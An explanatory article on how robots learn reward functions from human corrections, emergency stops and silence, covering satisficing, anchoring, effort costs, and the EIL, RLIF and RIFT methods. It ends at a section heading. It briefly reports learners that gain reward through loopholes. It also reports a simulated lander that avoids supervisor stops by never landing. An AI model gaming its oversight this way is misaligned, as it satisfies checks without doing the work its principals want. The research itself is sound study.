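# How satisficing, effort and silence in human corrections mislead reward learning

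## How a learner turns corrections into evidence about reward

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system uses a person's behaviour to estimate what they want, instead of pursuing an objective that a programmer wrote in advance. The estimate is a reward function, which gives every way of doing a task a number, higher for the ways the person likes better. A robot then plans the behaviour that scores highest. Corrections are one source of evidence for the estimate. A correction is a change a person makes to what the robot is doing, such as pushing its arm or briefly taking over the controls.

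Writing the reward by hand is difficult. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a household robot and a car in busy traffic, where success is hard to express as a formula. It also describes systems that got high scores through loopholes without doing the intended task. People can instead supply a full demonstration, a choice between two recorded behaviours, a score, a sentence of advice or a correction. Someone who gives corrections watches and steps in where something looks wrong, without having to perform the whole task or rate anything.

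Traditional robot controllers ignore any information in a person's push. Most use impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring and damper tied it to its planned path, so it gives way to a push and then returns. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues argued that this wastes information. In their example, a robot carries a coffee mug so high above a table that the mug would break if it slipped, and a person pushes the arm down. Under impedance control, the mug rises again when the person lets go, so they must keep pushing until the task ends. Bajcsy and colleagues instead treated the push as evidence that the robot's objective was wrong, since the person would not have needed to push a robot that already had their objective.

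In the resulting loop, the robot acts on its current estimate, the person watches and may correct, and the robot revises the estimate and replans the rest of the task. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes the method in detail, and several later methods build on it.

### Features, weights and imperfect choices

A feature is a measurable property of behaviour, such as the height of a cup above the table, the tilt of the cup, or the length of the path. The standard reward is a weighted sum of features:

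R(ξ; θ) = θ · Φ(ξ)

Here ξ is a path from start to goal, Φ(ξ) lists the total of each feature along that path, and θ lists the weights. A person who fears spills penalizes tilt heavily, and someone in a hurry does the same for path length. The robot already knows the features and has to learn the weights.

To do so it needs a model of how a person with given weights would act. The simplest candidate is a person who always picks the best option, but then one clumsy push would rule out the true weights for good. Most work therefore uses the Boltzmann choice model, in which a person picks better options exponentially more often:

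P(c | θ) = exp(β R(c; θ)) / Σ exp(β R(c′; θ))

The sum in the denominator runs over every option c′ the person could have chosen, and β stands for how reliably they choose. A β of 0 describes someone who chooses at random, and an infinite β describes someone who never errs (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*). With β = 1, an option worth one unit more than its rival is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen, and an option worth two units more is about 7.4 times as likely. The probabilities depend only on the product of β and the weights, so they stay the same if every weight is doubled and β is halved. Bobu and colleagues therefore fix the length of the weight vector before they compare values of β.

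The learner uses Bayes' rule to invert this model and infer the weights from the person's choices. After each choice, it raises its belief in the weights that made the choice likely and lowers its belief in the others. For physical corrections, Losey and colleagues take the options to be the forces the person could apply. The value of each force is the long-run reward it would bring when combined with the robot's own action, assuming the robot acts optimally afterwards. The reward also includes a penalty of λ times the squared size of the force, because the person would rather have the job done without effort.

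### From a push to new weights

Computing this model exactly for a moving arm takes too long to be useful during the task, so Losey and colleagues use an approximation that runs while the person is still pushing.

It begins with a guess at the path the person has in mind. A push acts on the arm at one moment, but the person presumably does not want a single kink in an otherwise unchanged motion. So the learner bends the planned path ξ_R in the direction of the push:

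ξ_H = ξ_R + μ A⁻¹ U_H

U_H contains the force at the moment of contact and zeros everywhere else. The matrix A ties each point of the path to its neighbours, which spreads the push smoothly along the motion while the two ends stay put, and μ sets how far the path bends. The learner then takes the bent path ξ_H to be one that the person prefers to ξ_R. More exactly, it models the person as choosing a path with high reward that also stays close to the robot's own:

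P(ξ_H | ξ_R; θ) ∝ exp(R(ξ_H; θ) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

What remains is to find the weights that best explain the bent paths seen so far without straying too far from the initial guess. After an approximation to the denominator, the answer is a single line:

θ_new = θ_old + α (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

The feature-difference update raises the weight on a feature if the bent path has more of it than the planned path, and lowers the weight if it has less. The step size α sets how much the weight changes. The robot then replans under the new weights. Because the correction changes the weights and not just the path, it also affects parts of the task that the person has not touched. For example, a push away from one obstacle also makes the robot stay farther from the next one.

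The effort penalty drops out of the update. Losey and colleagues point out that the term does not contain θ, so in the approximated formula it does not affect which weights come out best. In the exact formula, λ also appears in the denominator alongside θ, so how hard pushing is for the person would affect what the learner infers about their weights from a push.

The method works when people push towards a target. In simulations where the person followed the Boltzmann model, it lost only slightly more reward than a more complete Bayesian calculation (a normalised regret of 0.62 against 0.55). Bajcsy and colleagues also had ten people correct a seven-jointed arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or took it over a laptop. Participants used less force and spent less time pushing with the learning robot than with impedance control, and they rated its understanding of the task at 5.10 against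 1.70 on a seven-point scale. But the experimenters chose the objective, showed each participant the desired path and asked them to get the robot to follow it with as little intervention as possible. The study is therefore good evidence that the update can recover a known target from real pushes, but it did not test whether people with preferences of their own push all the way to what they prefer.

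### The cup example

A hypothetical example, invented for this reference, illustrates the assumptions. A robot carries a cup 40 cm above a table. The person's ideal height is 20 cm, and their loss is the squared distance from it, so the loss is 400 at 40 cm and zero at 20 cm. When the person moves the cup, a naive learner takes the height where the correction ends as the ideal.

The naive learner may look like a caricature, but the feature-difference update leads to the same place. Multiplied out, the person's reward −(h − 20)² is −h² + 40h plus a constant, which is a linear reward with two features, the height and its square. Suppose that the learner holds the weight on the squared height at −1, much as Losey and colleagues held the weight on path length fixed in their simulations, and learns only the weight on height. Its best guess at the ideal is always half that weight, and the update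 becomes

new guess = old guess + (α/2) × (height where the correction ends − old guess)

With α = 2, the guess moves in one step to the height where the correction ends. With a smaller α, it gets there gradually, as long as the person keeps bringing the cup to the same height. Either way, the guess settles at the height where the person no longer moves the cup. The learner is right if that height is 20 cm, but the arithmetic includes no test of whether it is.

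This is the endorsement reading, the assumption that uncorrected behaviour, or the point where a correction ends, is what the person wants. Other learners adopt it more openly. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) describe methods that wait until all the corrections are over and then learn by comparing the final path with the original. Li and colleagues object that even the final path may not show what the person wants. In their example, two robot arms carry a bag of groceries and the person can hold only one arm at a time. Steering one arm away from an obstacle brings the two together and squeezes the bag, so no part of the final path is right in every respect.

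A more cautious reading claims only that the corrected path is better than the original. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this reading, modeling the correction as a Boltzmann choice between those two paths. If the person is perfectly reliable, this reduces to one inequality, which requires the weights to score the corrected path at least as high as the original. A correction that moves the cup from 40 cm to 20 cm then implies that the ideal height is no higher than 30 cm, which is consistent with a true ideal of 5 cm. This reading is safer but much less informative. In the paper, five corrections left a wider range of possible rewards than five full demonstrations did. A learner that needs one height to carry the cup at still has to pick from the heights the correction allows, and the obvious pick is 20 cm,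 where the correction ended.

### Silence as a push of size zero

For most of a task, the person does nothing. Silence is a stretch of behaviour during which the person could have corrected the robot but did not. It needs no separate theory in this framework, because zero is one of the forces the person can choose.

Whether silence, treated as a zero push, counts as evidence depends on how the model is approximated. In the feature-difference update, a zero push leaves the path unchanged, so the two sets of features are equal and the weights don't change. In the full Boltzmann model, a person is more likely to do nothing if their weights favour the robot's plan than if they favour something else, so each silent moment should shift belief towards weights under which the robot is doing well. The approximation to the denominator removes this effect because it makes a zero push equally probable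 under all weights.

Emergency stops are the simplest case of the fuller treatment. A person who presses a stop button intervenes without showing the robot what to do instead. Larian and colleagues model this as a choice between pressing and not pressing, where not pressing stands for the robot completing its own path. On this model, a person who leaves the button alone has chosen that path over a halt.

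The cup example shows how strongly silence can count as evidence under this reading. Suppose the learner considers only two possible ideal heights, 20 cm and 40 cm, the person can only leave the cup at 40 cm or move it to 20 cm, and β is 0.01 per unit of loss. A person whose ideal is 40 cm would then leave the cup alone about 98 per cent of the time, and a person whose ideal is 20 cm would do so about 2 per cent of the time. One silent moment therefore multiplies the odds in favour of 40 cm by about 55. If the learner treats ten such moments as independent choices, it multiplies the odds by about 55 for each one. If the person wanted the cup at 20 cm but was looking out of the window, the learner becomes almost certain of the wrong height.

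A learner that ignores silence avoids this runaway confidence but ends up in much the same position, because it keeps planning from its old estimate and carries the cup at 40 cm until somebody objects. Bobu and colleagues note that a robot planning this way will typically expect no human input, because it is trying to do the task without help. When no input comes, it therefore has no reason to re-examine its estimate.

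### Random and systematic error

People's corrections are imprecise, and the Boltzmann model exists to absorb that. How much imprecision matters depends on whether the errors share a direction.

Suppose that the person aims for 20 cm each time but lands a few centimetres above or below it, with a standard deviation of 5 cm and no bias in either direction. A learner that averages the end heights of n independent corrections has a typical error of 5/√n: 5 cm after one correction, 1 cm after twenty-five, and 0.5 cm after a hundred. A learner that simply adopts the latest end height does not improve in this way. Random error slows learning and leaves the learner less certain, but the averaged estimate still converges on 20 cm. Bobu and colleagues illustrate this with a demonstration instead of a correction. They recorded a person guiding an arm to keep a cup close to a table, and compared the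 result with a computed, flawless version of the same motion. The human noise flattened the learner's probability distribution over the weights and lowered its estimate of β, but the most probable weights were still the correct ones.

Now suppose that the person's corrections end on average at 24 cm. The expected squared error of the averaged estimate is

4² + 5²/n

The second term shrinks towards zero as corrections accumulate, while the first stays at 16. This is systematic error, and in a reward learner it produces reward misinference, a gap between the reward the learner infers and the one the person holds, which more data of the same kind does not remove. It is also harder to notice than noise, because the learner's confidence grows with every correction while its estimate settles on 24.

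Losey and colleagues built this kind of error into one of their simulations. The simulated person wanted a cup nearer the table and did not care how close it came to their own body. Their pushes varied randomly around the ideal push but also tended to pull the cup towards them. The robot treated this bias as a preference and began to learn that closeness to the person mattered, so the person had to make further pushes to correct it. Random errors alone would have tended to cancel out in the learned weights, but the bias accumulated. On average, the person made corrections during 5.24 time steps, compared with 3.56 when the robot updated only the feature that had changed most.

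The Boltzmann model can represent very noisy corrections, since β can be as low as one likes, but it has no term for systematic bias, and real people have at least three such biases. They satisfice, accepting the first option that meets a standard instead of seeking the best one, so they leave alone any height within their tolerance, the distance from the ideal that they will accept. They under-correct, moving the cup toward the ideal but stopping short, because pushing further takes effort and care. And they stay silent for reasons other than approval, for instance because they did not see what the robot was doing. In the cup example, the robot starts at 40 cm, above the ideal height, so each of these habits leaves the cup too high and the errors do not cancel out.

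## Stopping when the behaviour is good enough

In two papers from 1955 and 1956, the economist Herbert Simon described satisficing as a way people decide when they lack the resources to compare every option. They look for an option that meets their aspiration level, the standard for what is acceptable. In *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026) give the example of someone who stops looking for an apartment after finding one that is good enough. They point out that a maximizer aims for a single best option, whereas a satisficer aims for a range of acceptable outcomes and behaves differently after reaching it.

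A person who corrects a robot may work in the same way, pushing until the behaviour meets their standard and then stopping. The Boltzmann model has no term for a standard, so a learner that uses it infers that the person probably preferred the place where they stopped to the other places they could have reached.

The size of the resulting error depends on how strict the standard is. Shinriki and colleagues note that satisficing and maximizing lead to the same choice if only the best option meets the aspiration level. The standard may also change. In their simulations of an agent that chooses repeatedly among uncertain payoffs, the agent kept exploring without settling when no option could reach the aspiration level, and adjusting the level to the evidence reduced its losses. People who correct a clumsy robot might lower their standards in a similar way, although these simulations are not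 evidence that they do.

### Same tolerance, different corrections

Suppose the person in the cup example, whose ideal cup height is 20 cm, has a tolerance of 5 cm and so leaves the cup alone between 15 and 25 cm. Two quite different kinds of people fit this description.

One person moves the cup only until its height is acceptable. If the robot carries it at 40 cm, they push it down to 25 cm. If the robot carries it at 5 cm, they lift it to 15 cm. If the robot carries it at 23 cm, they don't correct it.

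The other person has to make a fixed effort to step in at all, however small the correction. They might have to put down what they are doing and walk over. If this effort is as bad for them as 25 units of loss, they step in when their loss, (h − 20)², exceeds 25, which again means when the cup is more than 5 cm from the ideal. Once they have stepped in, pushing further takes no extra effort, so they move the cup all the way to 20 cm.

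| Robot's starting height | Person who stops at the edge | Person with a fixed cost |
|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | moves the cup to 25 cm | moves the cup to 20 cm |
| 23 cm | does nothing | does nothing |
| 5 cm | moves the cup to 15 cm | moves the cup to 20 cm |

A learner that adopts the endorsement reading gets the right answer from every correction the fixed-cost person makes. It makes mistakes only when that person is silent, for example by taking 23 cm as the ideal. With the edge-stopper, it makes mistakes both when the person corrects it and when they are silent.

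The learner can tell these two people apart if it sees corrections from starts on both sides of the acceptable range. The edge-stopper's corrections from 40 cm and 5 cm end 10 cm apart, while a fixed-cost person's end in the same place. Starts on only one side may not separate them. If the robot starts at 40 cm one day and 30 cm the next, the edge-stopper leaves the cup at 25 cm both times, and so would a fixed-cost person whose ideal was 25 cm.

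There are also two reasons why someone might stop at the edge, and they have different consequences. Some people are indifferent within the range. To them 25 cm really is as good as 20 cm, so a robot that stays at 25 cm does them no harm, even if it is mistaken in thinking 25 cm better than 22 cm. Others do prefer 20 cm but check the cup against their standard and stop as soon as it passes. The person in the example is of this kind. A robot that settles at 25 cm costs them 25 units of loss on every trip, and they never object. (Someone may also stop short because pushing further is hard work, but that is effort cost, a separate mechanism.)

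### People who adjust an estimate too little

Psychologists have described a similar habit, called anchoring, in people who estimate numbers. Their estimates tend to end up too close to the number they start from, the anchor. In an example from Simply Psychology's introductory page *Anchoring Bias & Adjustment Heuristic*, someone asked for the year of George Washington's election may start from 1776, a date they know, and move upwards, but not far enough.

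In *Are Adjustments Insufficient?* (2004), Epley and Gilovich compared people who had started from different anchors and found that their adjustments tended to be insufficient. In *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006), they asked why people adjust too little from anchors that they supply themselves. Their first set of experiments indicated that people stop once they reach a plausible value, and their second that people went further if they were both able and willing to look for a more accurate one. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson, in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* (2010), describe the supposed process as a loop in which people test an estimate, adjust it if it is not good enough, and test again. Since most people find a wide range of values plausible, the loop tends to end near the anchor. Wilson, Houston and colleagues credit Quattrone and others (1984)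 with a version in which people adjust until they are just inside the plausible range, which is what the edge-stopper does with the cup.

This parallel is imperfect because the people in these experiments mostly chose their own starting value, whereas a robot imposes one. Epley and Gilovich reported in *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001) that participants spoke of adjusting only when the anchor was their own. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) offers a rival explanation, reporting evidence that people avoid adjustments that feel too extreme. Someone with that aversion might stop pushing the cup at 25 cm because 15 cm already seemed a large change, even if 25 cm was still above what they would accept.

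The account has also failed some recent tests. If people adjust step by step, those with less time should end up nearer the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, could not confirm this in four studies with 898 participants. The anchoring effect disappeared in the two studies that replaced the usual format with a visual scale or a choice between two answers. Moving a cup by hand is arguably more like using a visual scale than like guessing a date. Röseler and colleagues would discard the current version of the model, though they still expect some model of adjustment to succeed. So the psychology clearly describes how edge-stopping could work, but gives only weak grounds for assuming that people do it when they correct a robot.

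### The error follows the robot's starting behaviour

For the edge-stopper, the height where a correction ends is always the acceptable height nearest to where the robot started:

- 25 cm if the robot starts above 25 cm
- 15 cm if the robot starts below 15 cm
- the robot's own height if it starts in between

The learner's error is therefore in the same direction as the robot's original error, and its size is 5 cm or the size of the original error, whichever is smaller. A robot that starts too high learns an ideal that is too high. The inferred reward thus depends on the initial behaviour the designers gave the robot, which has nothing to do with the person. If two robots serve the same person, and one starts out carrying cups at 40 cm and the other at 5 cm, they will learn ideals 10 cm apart.

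Repeating the correction does not help as long as the robot starts on the same side. With a step size α of 1, the feature-difference update moves the learner's guess halfway to the height where each correction ends. From 40 cm, the guess goes to 32.5, then 28.75, then about 26.9, approaching 25 without passing it. Averaging the end heights does no better, since a hundred corrections that end at 25 cm average 25 cm.

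Once the robot carries the cup at 25 cm, the person stops correcting it. Under the Boltzmann model, this silence strengthens the wrong conclusion that 25 cm is the person's ideal. Suppose the learner compares an ideal of 25 cm with an ideal of 20 cm, the person can either leave the cup at 25 cm or move it to 20 cm, and β is again 0.01 per unit of loss. Each trip without a correction then multiplies the odds in favour of 25 cm by about 1.28. This is much smaller than the factor of 55 in the earlier example, because the two heights are so close that the person is only slightly more likely to leave the cup alone if the ideal is 25 cm than if it is 20 cm. Still, after twenty trips the odds have grown by a factor of almost 150.

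The bias is smaller if people correct in coarse steps. Someone who lowers the cup 2 cm at a time and checks it after each step will stop somewhere between 23 and 25 cm. Averaged over many starting heights above the range, they stop at 24 cm, so the error is 4 cm instead of 5. Someone who lowers it 10 cm at a time overshoots the edge by 5 cm on average, so their average error is zero, although any single correction may be off by as much as 5 cm. People who adjust in small steps therefore give more misleading corrections here, although we would expect the opposite if noise were the only problem.

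Starting the robot from both sides of the ideal can cancel the error, but only if the starts are balanced. The corrections from 40 cm and from 5 cm end at 25 and 15 cm, which average to 20 cm, the true ideal. Three corrections from above and one from below would average 22.5 cm. A learner can avoid this problem by taking the midpoint of the two edges instead of the average of all the corrections.

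The other condition is that the tolerance is symmetric, and balancing the corrections doesn't ensure this. Suppose the ideal height is 20 cm, but the person accepts a cup 5 cm too high and only 2 cm too low because they worry about hitting the table. The corrections then end at 25 and 18 cm, and the midpoint is 21.5 cm. The learner can't detect the asymmetry from the end points, because different ideals can produce the same ones. For example, edges at 15 and 25 cm fit an ideal of 20 cm with a tolerance of 5 cm each way, but also an ideal of 22 cm with a tolerance of 3 cm upwards and 7 cm downwards. Asymmetry is probably common in practice, since in many tasks an error in one direction is dangerous while an error in the other is only inconvenient.

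A robot that learns as it goes will rarely try heights both above and below the acceptable range. After the first few corrections it carries the cup at or just above 25 cm, and it would have to carry the cup too low on purpose to find the lower edge. The person would then get worse behaviour for a while, without knowing that the robot was testing what they would accept.

### Learning the acceptable range

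The main reply to these problems is that the learner is trying to infer too much. If people use corrections to show which behaviour is acceptable, the learner should infer the acceptable range rather than the ideal. On this view, a correction from 40 cm to 25 cm shows that 25 cm is acceptable and 40 cm was not.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues built a method on this idea in *Learning from Interventions* (2020) and extended it in *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021). In their setting, a person watches a car drive itself and takes the wheel when necessary. They argue that a robot must ask the expert about every situation to learn to be optimal everywhere, but that a robot that only needs to be good enough can learn much faster from when people step in and when they don't.

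Expert Intervention Learning, or EIL, assumes that the person regards some combinations of situation and action as good enough. While the car stays within this region, the person does nothing, even if they would have driven differently. As soon as it leaves, they take over and steer it back. The method learns a score Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s, where a lower score is better, and the car always takes the action with the lowest score. The score does not add up future rewards, as a value function in reinforcement learning would. It only has to satisfy three kinds of constraint:

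- Q(s, a) ≤ B for steps that the person let pass
- Q(s, a) > B for the last steps before the person took over
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for steps under the person's control, where a is what the person did and a′ is any other action

B is the threshold between good enough and bad. Spencer and colleagues set it to zero, but the value is arbitrary because the scores can shift up or down to fit it.

The second constraint requires deciding how many steps before a takeover to mark as bad, because the car has usually been heading for trouble for a while by the time the person grabs the wheel. The controller in the experiments planned 15 steps ahead, about three metres, so Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad and the earlier ones as good enough. Their method can also mark the first part of the person's own driving as bad, because the car should avoid the place where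 the person had to take over, even though the person's actions there are worth copying. They left this option off when the driver was skilled.

No score is likely to satisfy every constraint, so the method penalises each violation, more heavily the larger it is, and looks for the scores with the lowest total penalty. A weight λ sets how much the person's actions count relative to the timing of their takeovers. The car then drives again with the new scores, and the method refits them to all the steps collected so far. Spencer and colleagues prove that at least one of the controllers produced along the way does nearly as well, in the situations it creates, as the best fixed set of scores could have done over all the rounds. The result also holds if the person supplies only emergency stops.

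HG-DAgger, the closest rival to EIL, learns only from the person's actions after they take over. Spencer and colleagues construct a small example in which this fails. A car can turn left or right at the start, and turning left always leads to a place where the person takes over and shows how to recover. A learner that turns left and then recovers perfectly has copied every human action, so HG-DAgger does not correct it and the person has to intervene on every run, whereas EIL penalizes the left turn itself.

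They then tested the methods on a one-tenth-scale car that chose among 64 short manoeuvres. Its score was a weighted sum of features such as curvature, distance to the nearest obstacle and distance from a reference path. In simulation, where the expert was a set of hand-tuned weights, EIL learned to drive better than the alternatives, with fewer steps of expert control and fewer steps overall. Behaviour cloning, the third method, copies complete demonstrations. With a real car and a human expert, the results for a sharp right turn were as follows:

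| | Human-controlled steps until no collisions | Total steps until no collisions | Jerkiness of final driving | Mean distance to obstacles (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 |
| Behaviour cloning | more than 1,680 | more than 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 |

HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions sooner, but its car weaved because it had mostly copied abrupt recovery driving. EIL's car had also learned from the smooth stretches where the person did not intervene, and its steering was much closer to the human's. So the silent stretches carried useful information in this experiment.

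The last column, which deserves more attention than the paper gives it, shows that the human driver stayed 0.675 m from obstacles on average, while the EIL car stayed 0.396 m away. We would expect such a gap from a learner that aims only to avoid intervention, because the car could become good enough for the person to leave it alone without driving as the person would. But the cars trained by the other two methods drove about as close to obstacles, so how EIL interprets silence can't be the whole explanation.

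A learner that learns a range still depends on the person's tolerance. In simulation, Spencer and colleagues varied how bad the car's action had to be before the expert stepped in, and compared results after 200 time steps. A very strict expert intervened so early that the car rarely encountered the varied situations it needed to learn from, and this also took more of the expert's time. A very lax expert almost never intervened, so the car got neither corrections nor demonstrations and failed to learn. The method worked best when the expert's tolerance was between these extremes.

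It also needs the tolerance to stay constant. The human in the real-car experiment was told to intervene as consistently as possible. In a third experiment, on a simulated racing game, the expert was a neural network that often gave very different scores to similar-looking situations. EIL and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first and then plateaued, because some bad situations were labelled as good and some good ones as bad. Spencer and colleagues suggest that a novice human might have a similar effect. A later method, MILE, explicitly models the decision to intervene instead of assuming a sharp boundary.

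A deeper difficulty is that the robot has to carry the cup at some particular height, and an acceptable range doesn't tell it which one. In EIL, the first constraint is met by any score below B, so the person's silence doesn't rank the acceptable behaviours. But the robot always chooses the behaviour with the lowest score. If the score is a straight line in height and the robot has only ever started too high, it learns that higher is worse, so dragging the cup along the table gets the lowest score. The robot will then go down until the person objects at 15 cm. If the score can also curve, and both edges are known, a parabola that crosses the threshold at 15 and 25 cm has its lowest point at 20 cm. This is correct only because the person's tolerance happens to be symmetric, like the parabola. With edges at 18 and 25 cm, a parabola would put the robot at 21.5 cm.

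### Avoiding intervention without doing the task

A cup at 25 cm is at least a tolerable result, but some behaviour that nobody would interrupt is useless. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, show this with a simulated lunar lander whose supervisor triggers an emergency stop when the craft descends too fast near the ground. The lander can satisfy this supervisor either by landing gently or by never going near the ground. A learner that aimed only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground.

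Pronovost and colleagues explain the problem geometrically. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and they describe each policy by its occupancy, which records how much of its time it spends taking each action in each state, with early steps counting more than later ones. If the robot may randomize its actions, the set of all achievable occupancies is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and straight edges, such as a polygon or a cut gem. A function φ(s, a) gives the probability that the supervisor intervenes when the robot takes action a in state s. The expected amount of intervention is then

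I(d) = Σ d(s, a) φ(s, a)

where d is the occupancy. This is linear in d, and a linear function on a polytope takes its minimum on a face. The face can be a single corner, an edge, or something much larger.

For example, if a cup can be at only three heights, 40, 25 and 20 cm, a policy that randomizes among them is a mixture of the three, so the possible policies form a triangle with one height at each corner. If the person objects only to 40 cm, the policies that never provoke an objection make up the whole edge between 25 and 20 cm. Minimizing interventions brings the learner to this edge but does not favour any point on it over another.

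How much this matters depends on what the face contains. If the supervisor intervenes whenever the robot does anything other than the single best action, the face shrinks to one point and avoiding intervention amounts to doing the task well. If the supervisor objects to only one bad action in one state, nearly everything is left. Pronovost and colleagues therefore measure the informativeness of supervision by the largest difference in true reward between two behaviours on the face:

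sup ⟨d − d′, r*⟩, over all d and d′ on the minimal-intervention face

Here r* is the person's true reward, and a smaller value means more informative supervision. If the value is ε, any behaviour on the face is within ε of the best one there. For a person who accepts any cup between 15 and 25 cm, the best behaviour on the face has a loss of 0 and the worst has a loss of 25, so the value is 25. With a tolerance of 1 cm, the value would be 1. For the lander, the value is the difference between landing and not landing.

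Someone who judged the task as a whole would sooner or later step in if a lander never landed, and that behaviour would drop out of the face. This doesn't help methods based on whether each moment is good enough, because a lander hovering safely above the ground is doing nothing wrong at any given moment. The failure lies in the whole flight, so a supervisor who watches for danger has no particular moment at which to object. The learner also can't tell from its own data whether the face it has reached is narrow, because calculating the measure of informativeness requires r*, which the learner doesn't have.

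A method must therefore use something other than interventions to select a behaviour from the face, and the two methods that Pronovost and colleagues compare differ in what they use. RLIF, which Luo and others published in 2024, trains a robot by reinforcement learning with a reward of −1 for each intervention and 0 otherwise. Its form of reinforcement learning also rewards variety in the robot's actions. Pronovost and colleagues prove that, as the weight on variety becomes very small, this is equivalent to removing every action that leads to intervention and then training with a reward of zero, which does not favour landing over hovering.

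Their own method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning or RIFT, starts from a prior policy π₀, a rough policy that the robot already has, and penalizes departures from it. It maximizes the discounted sum over time of

−φ(s, a) − ω · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL measures how far the new policy's choice of actions has moved from the prior's, and ω sets how much this counts. For very small ω, the interventions settle which actions are allowed, and among those the robot favours the ones that the prior makes likely. Pronovost and colleagues prove that the result provokes fewer interventions than the prior did, unless the prior already provoked as few as possible. RLIF carries no such guarantee and can increase interventions if the weight on variety is too large. The guarantee for RIFT covers only interventions, however. It does not promise that the robot will do the task any better.

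In the experiments, the supervisor was an optimal policy that stopped the robot when an action was worse than the best one by more than a set margin. The tasks were the lander, a running robot and a walking robot. RIFT consistently beat RLIF across them, with the largest gap where interventions were least informative and the prior was good. RLIF did well when interventions were highly informative. The running robot trained with RLIF bounced up and down and crept forward, while the one trained with RIFT ran faster.

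On the lander, Pronovost and colleagues also tested the methods with flawed interventions. When the interventions were left unaltered, RLIF succeeded in 62 per cent of flights in one set of runs, plus or minus 16 points, and RIFT in 99 per cent. When every stop came 32 steps late, RLIF fell to 1 per cent and RIFT stayed at 99. When the supervisor missed 99 per cent of the steps at which they should have intervened, RIFT still succeeded 95 per cent of the time and RLIF 20 per cent. These misses are random, so on average they shrink the penalty for bad actions without changing which actions are bad. This would not hold for a person who consistently overlooks the same fault. False alarms hurt RIFT more than delays or misses did, because each one ends the flight and hides everything that would have followed. When 99 per cent of good flights would have ended in a false alarm, RIFT's success fell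 to 61 per cent, about the same as RLIF's 59.

Pronovost and colleagues acknowledge that these are simulations without human supervisors. A flight also counted as a success if its total reward reached 200, so a 99 per cent success rate gives little information about how close the landings were to the best possible.

RIFT's advantage comes from its prior policies, which had learned by copying demonstrations from the optimal policy and so already contained information about how to land. When Pronovost and colleagues instead gave RIFT a prior trained only to avoid interventions, which succeeded nearly half the time, RIFT barely changed its success rate. If the prior chooses among all actions with equal probability, RIFT reduces to RLIF. Pronovost and colleagues also prove that whenever the face contains more than one behaviour, any rule for picking one will pick wrongly for some possible reward.

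With a less helpful prior, RIFT can do worse than RLIF, as the cup robot shows. Suppose the robot's prior is the behaviour it arrived with, a height of 40 cm give or take 2 cm, modelled as a normal distribution. RIFT rules out everything above 25 cm and then favours the allowed heights that are most likely under the prior, which are those just below 25 cm. Its average loss is about 23. RLIF has no prior, so it would spread its choices evenly between 15 and 25 cm, and its average loss would be only about 8. Staying near the prior helps the lander because that prior came from demonstrations of landing, so it supplies what the interventions leave out. But it takes the cup robot to the edge of the range nearest its original mistake, where the edge-stopper's own corrections had already left it.

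## Partial and careless physical corrections

Someone with no tolerance for error may still leave the cup too high, because pushing a robot arm takes effort. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) lists this trade-off between precision and physical effort among three assumptions that earlier research made about corrections. A person who makes the trade-off under-corrects, stopping when more precision is no longer worth the effort.

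### How effort cuts a correction short

Suppose the effort of a correction grows with the square of the distance the person moves the cup. They then choose the height x that minimises

(x − ideal)² + k(x − start)²

where k sets how heavily effort counts against the loss from a wrong height. Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = (ideal + k × start) / (1 + k)

The cup therefore ends at a weighted average of the height the person wants and the height the robot gave it. If k = 0.25, the person wants 20 cm and the robot starts the cup at 40 cm, it ends at 24 cm. At that point, pushing further would reduce the loss by 8 units per centimetre and add effort at the same rate, so the person stops.

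This person always leaves the same fraction k/(1 + k) of the robot's error uncorrected, which here is one fifth. They leave 4 cm if the robot starts at 40 cm and 2 cm if it starts at 30 cm. The edge-stopper would leave 5 cm both times.

The value of k depends on the robot as well as the person. Losey and colleagues deliberately kept the spring-like resistance of impedance control, because a person who feels no resistance can't easily tell where the robot is heading or whether it needs more correction. Their model sets the effort penalty to the square of the force. Holding a spring twice as far from its resting point takes twice the force, so the penalty in the cup example grows with the square of the distance. Doubling the spring's stiffness also doubles the force at every distance, which quadruples k. The same person, with the same ideal, would push the cup to 24 cm on one robot and only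 to 30 cm on the stiffer one.

### What the learner has to assume about effort

A learner that allows for effort can work backwards from the end of the push. If it assumes an effort weight of k′, it infers

inferred ideal = (1 + k′)x − k′ × start

and its error is

(k′ − k)(ideal − start) / (1 + k)

The error disappears if k′ equals k. A learner that ignores effort sets k′ to zero and infers 24 cm, and one that sets it to 0.5 infers 16 cm. Overestimating the person's reluctance to push is therefore as harmful here as ignoring it, and a single correction doesn't show which value of k′ is right. Compensation also amplifies noise. If the end heights scatter by 5 cm, the inferred ideals scatter by 5(1 + k′) cm, which is 6.25 cm when k′ is 0.25.

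Losey and colleagues' starting model already includes this compensation, with λ in place of k. With λ = 0.25, the exact model gives 20 cm as the most probable ideal after a push to 24 cm. The feature-difference update drops the effort term and gives 24 cm with a step size of 2.

### Repeated corrections

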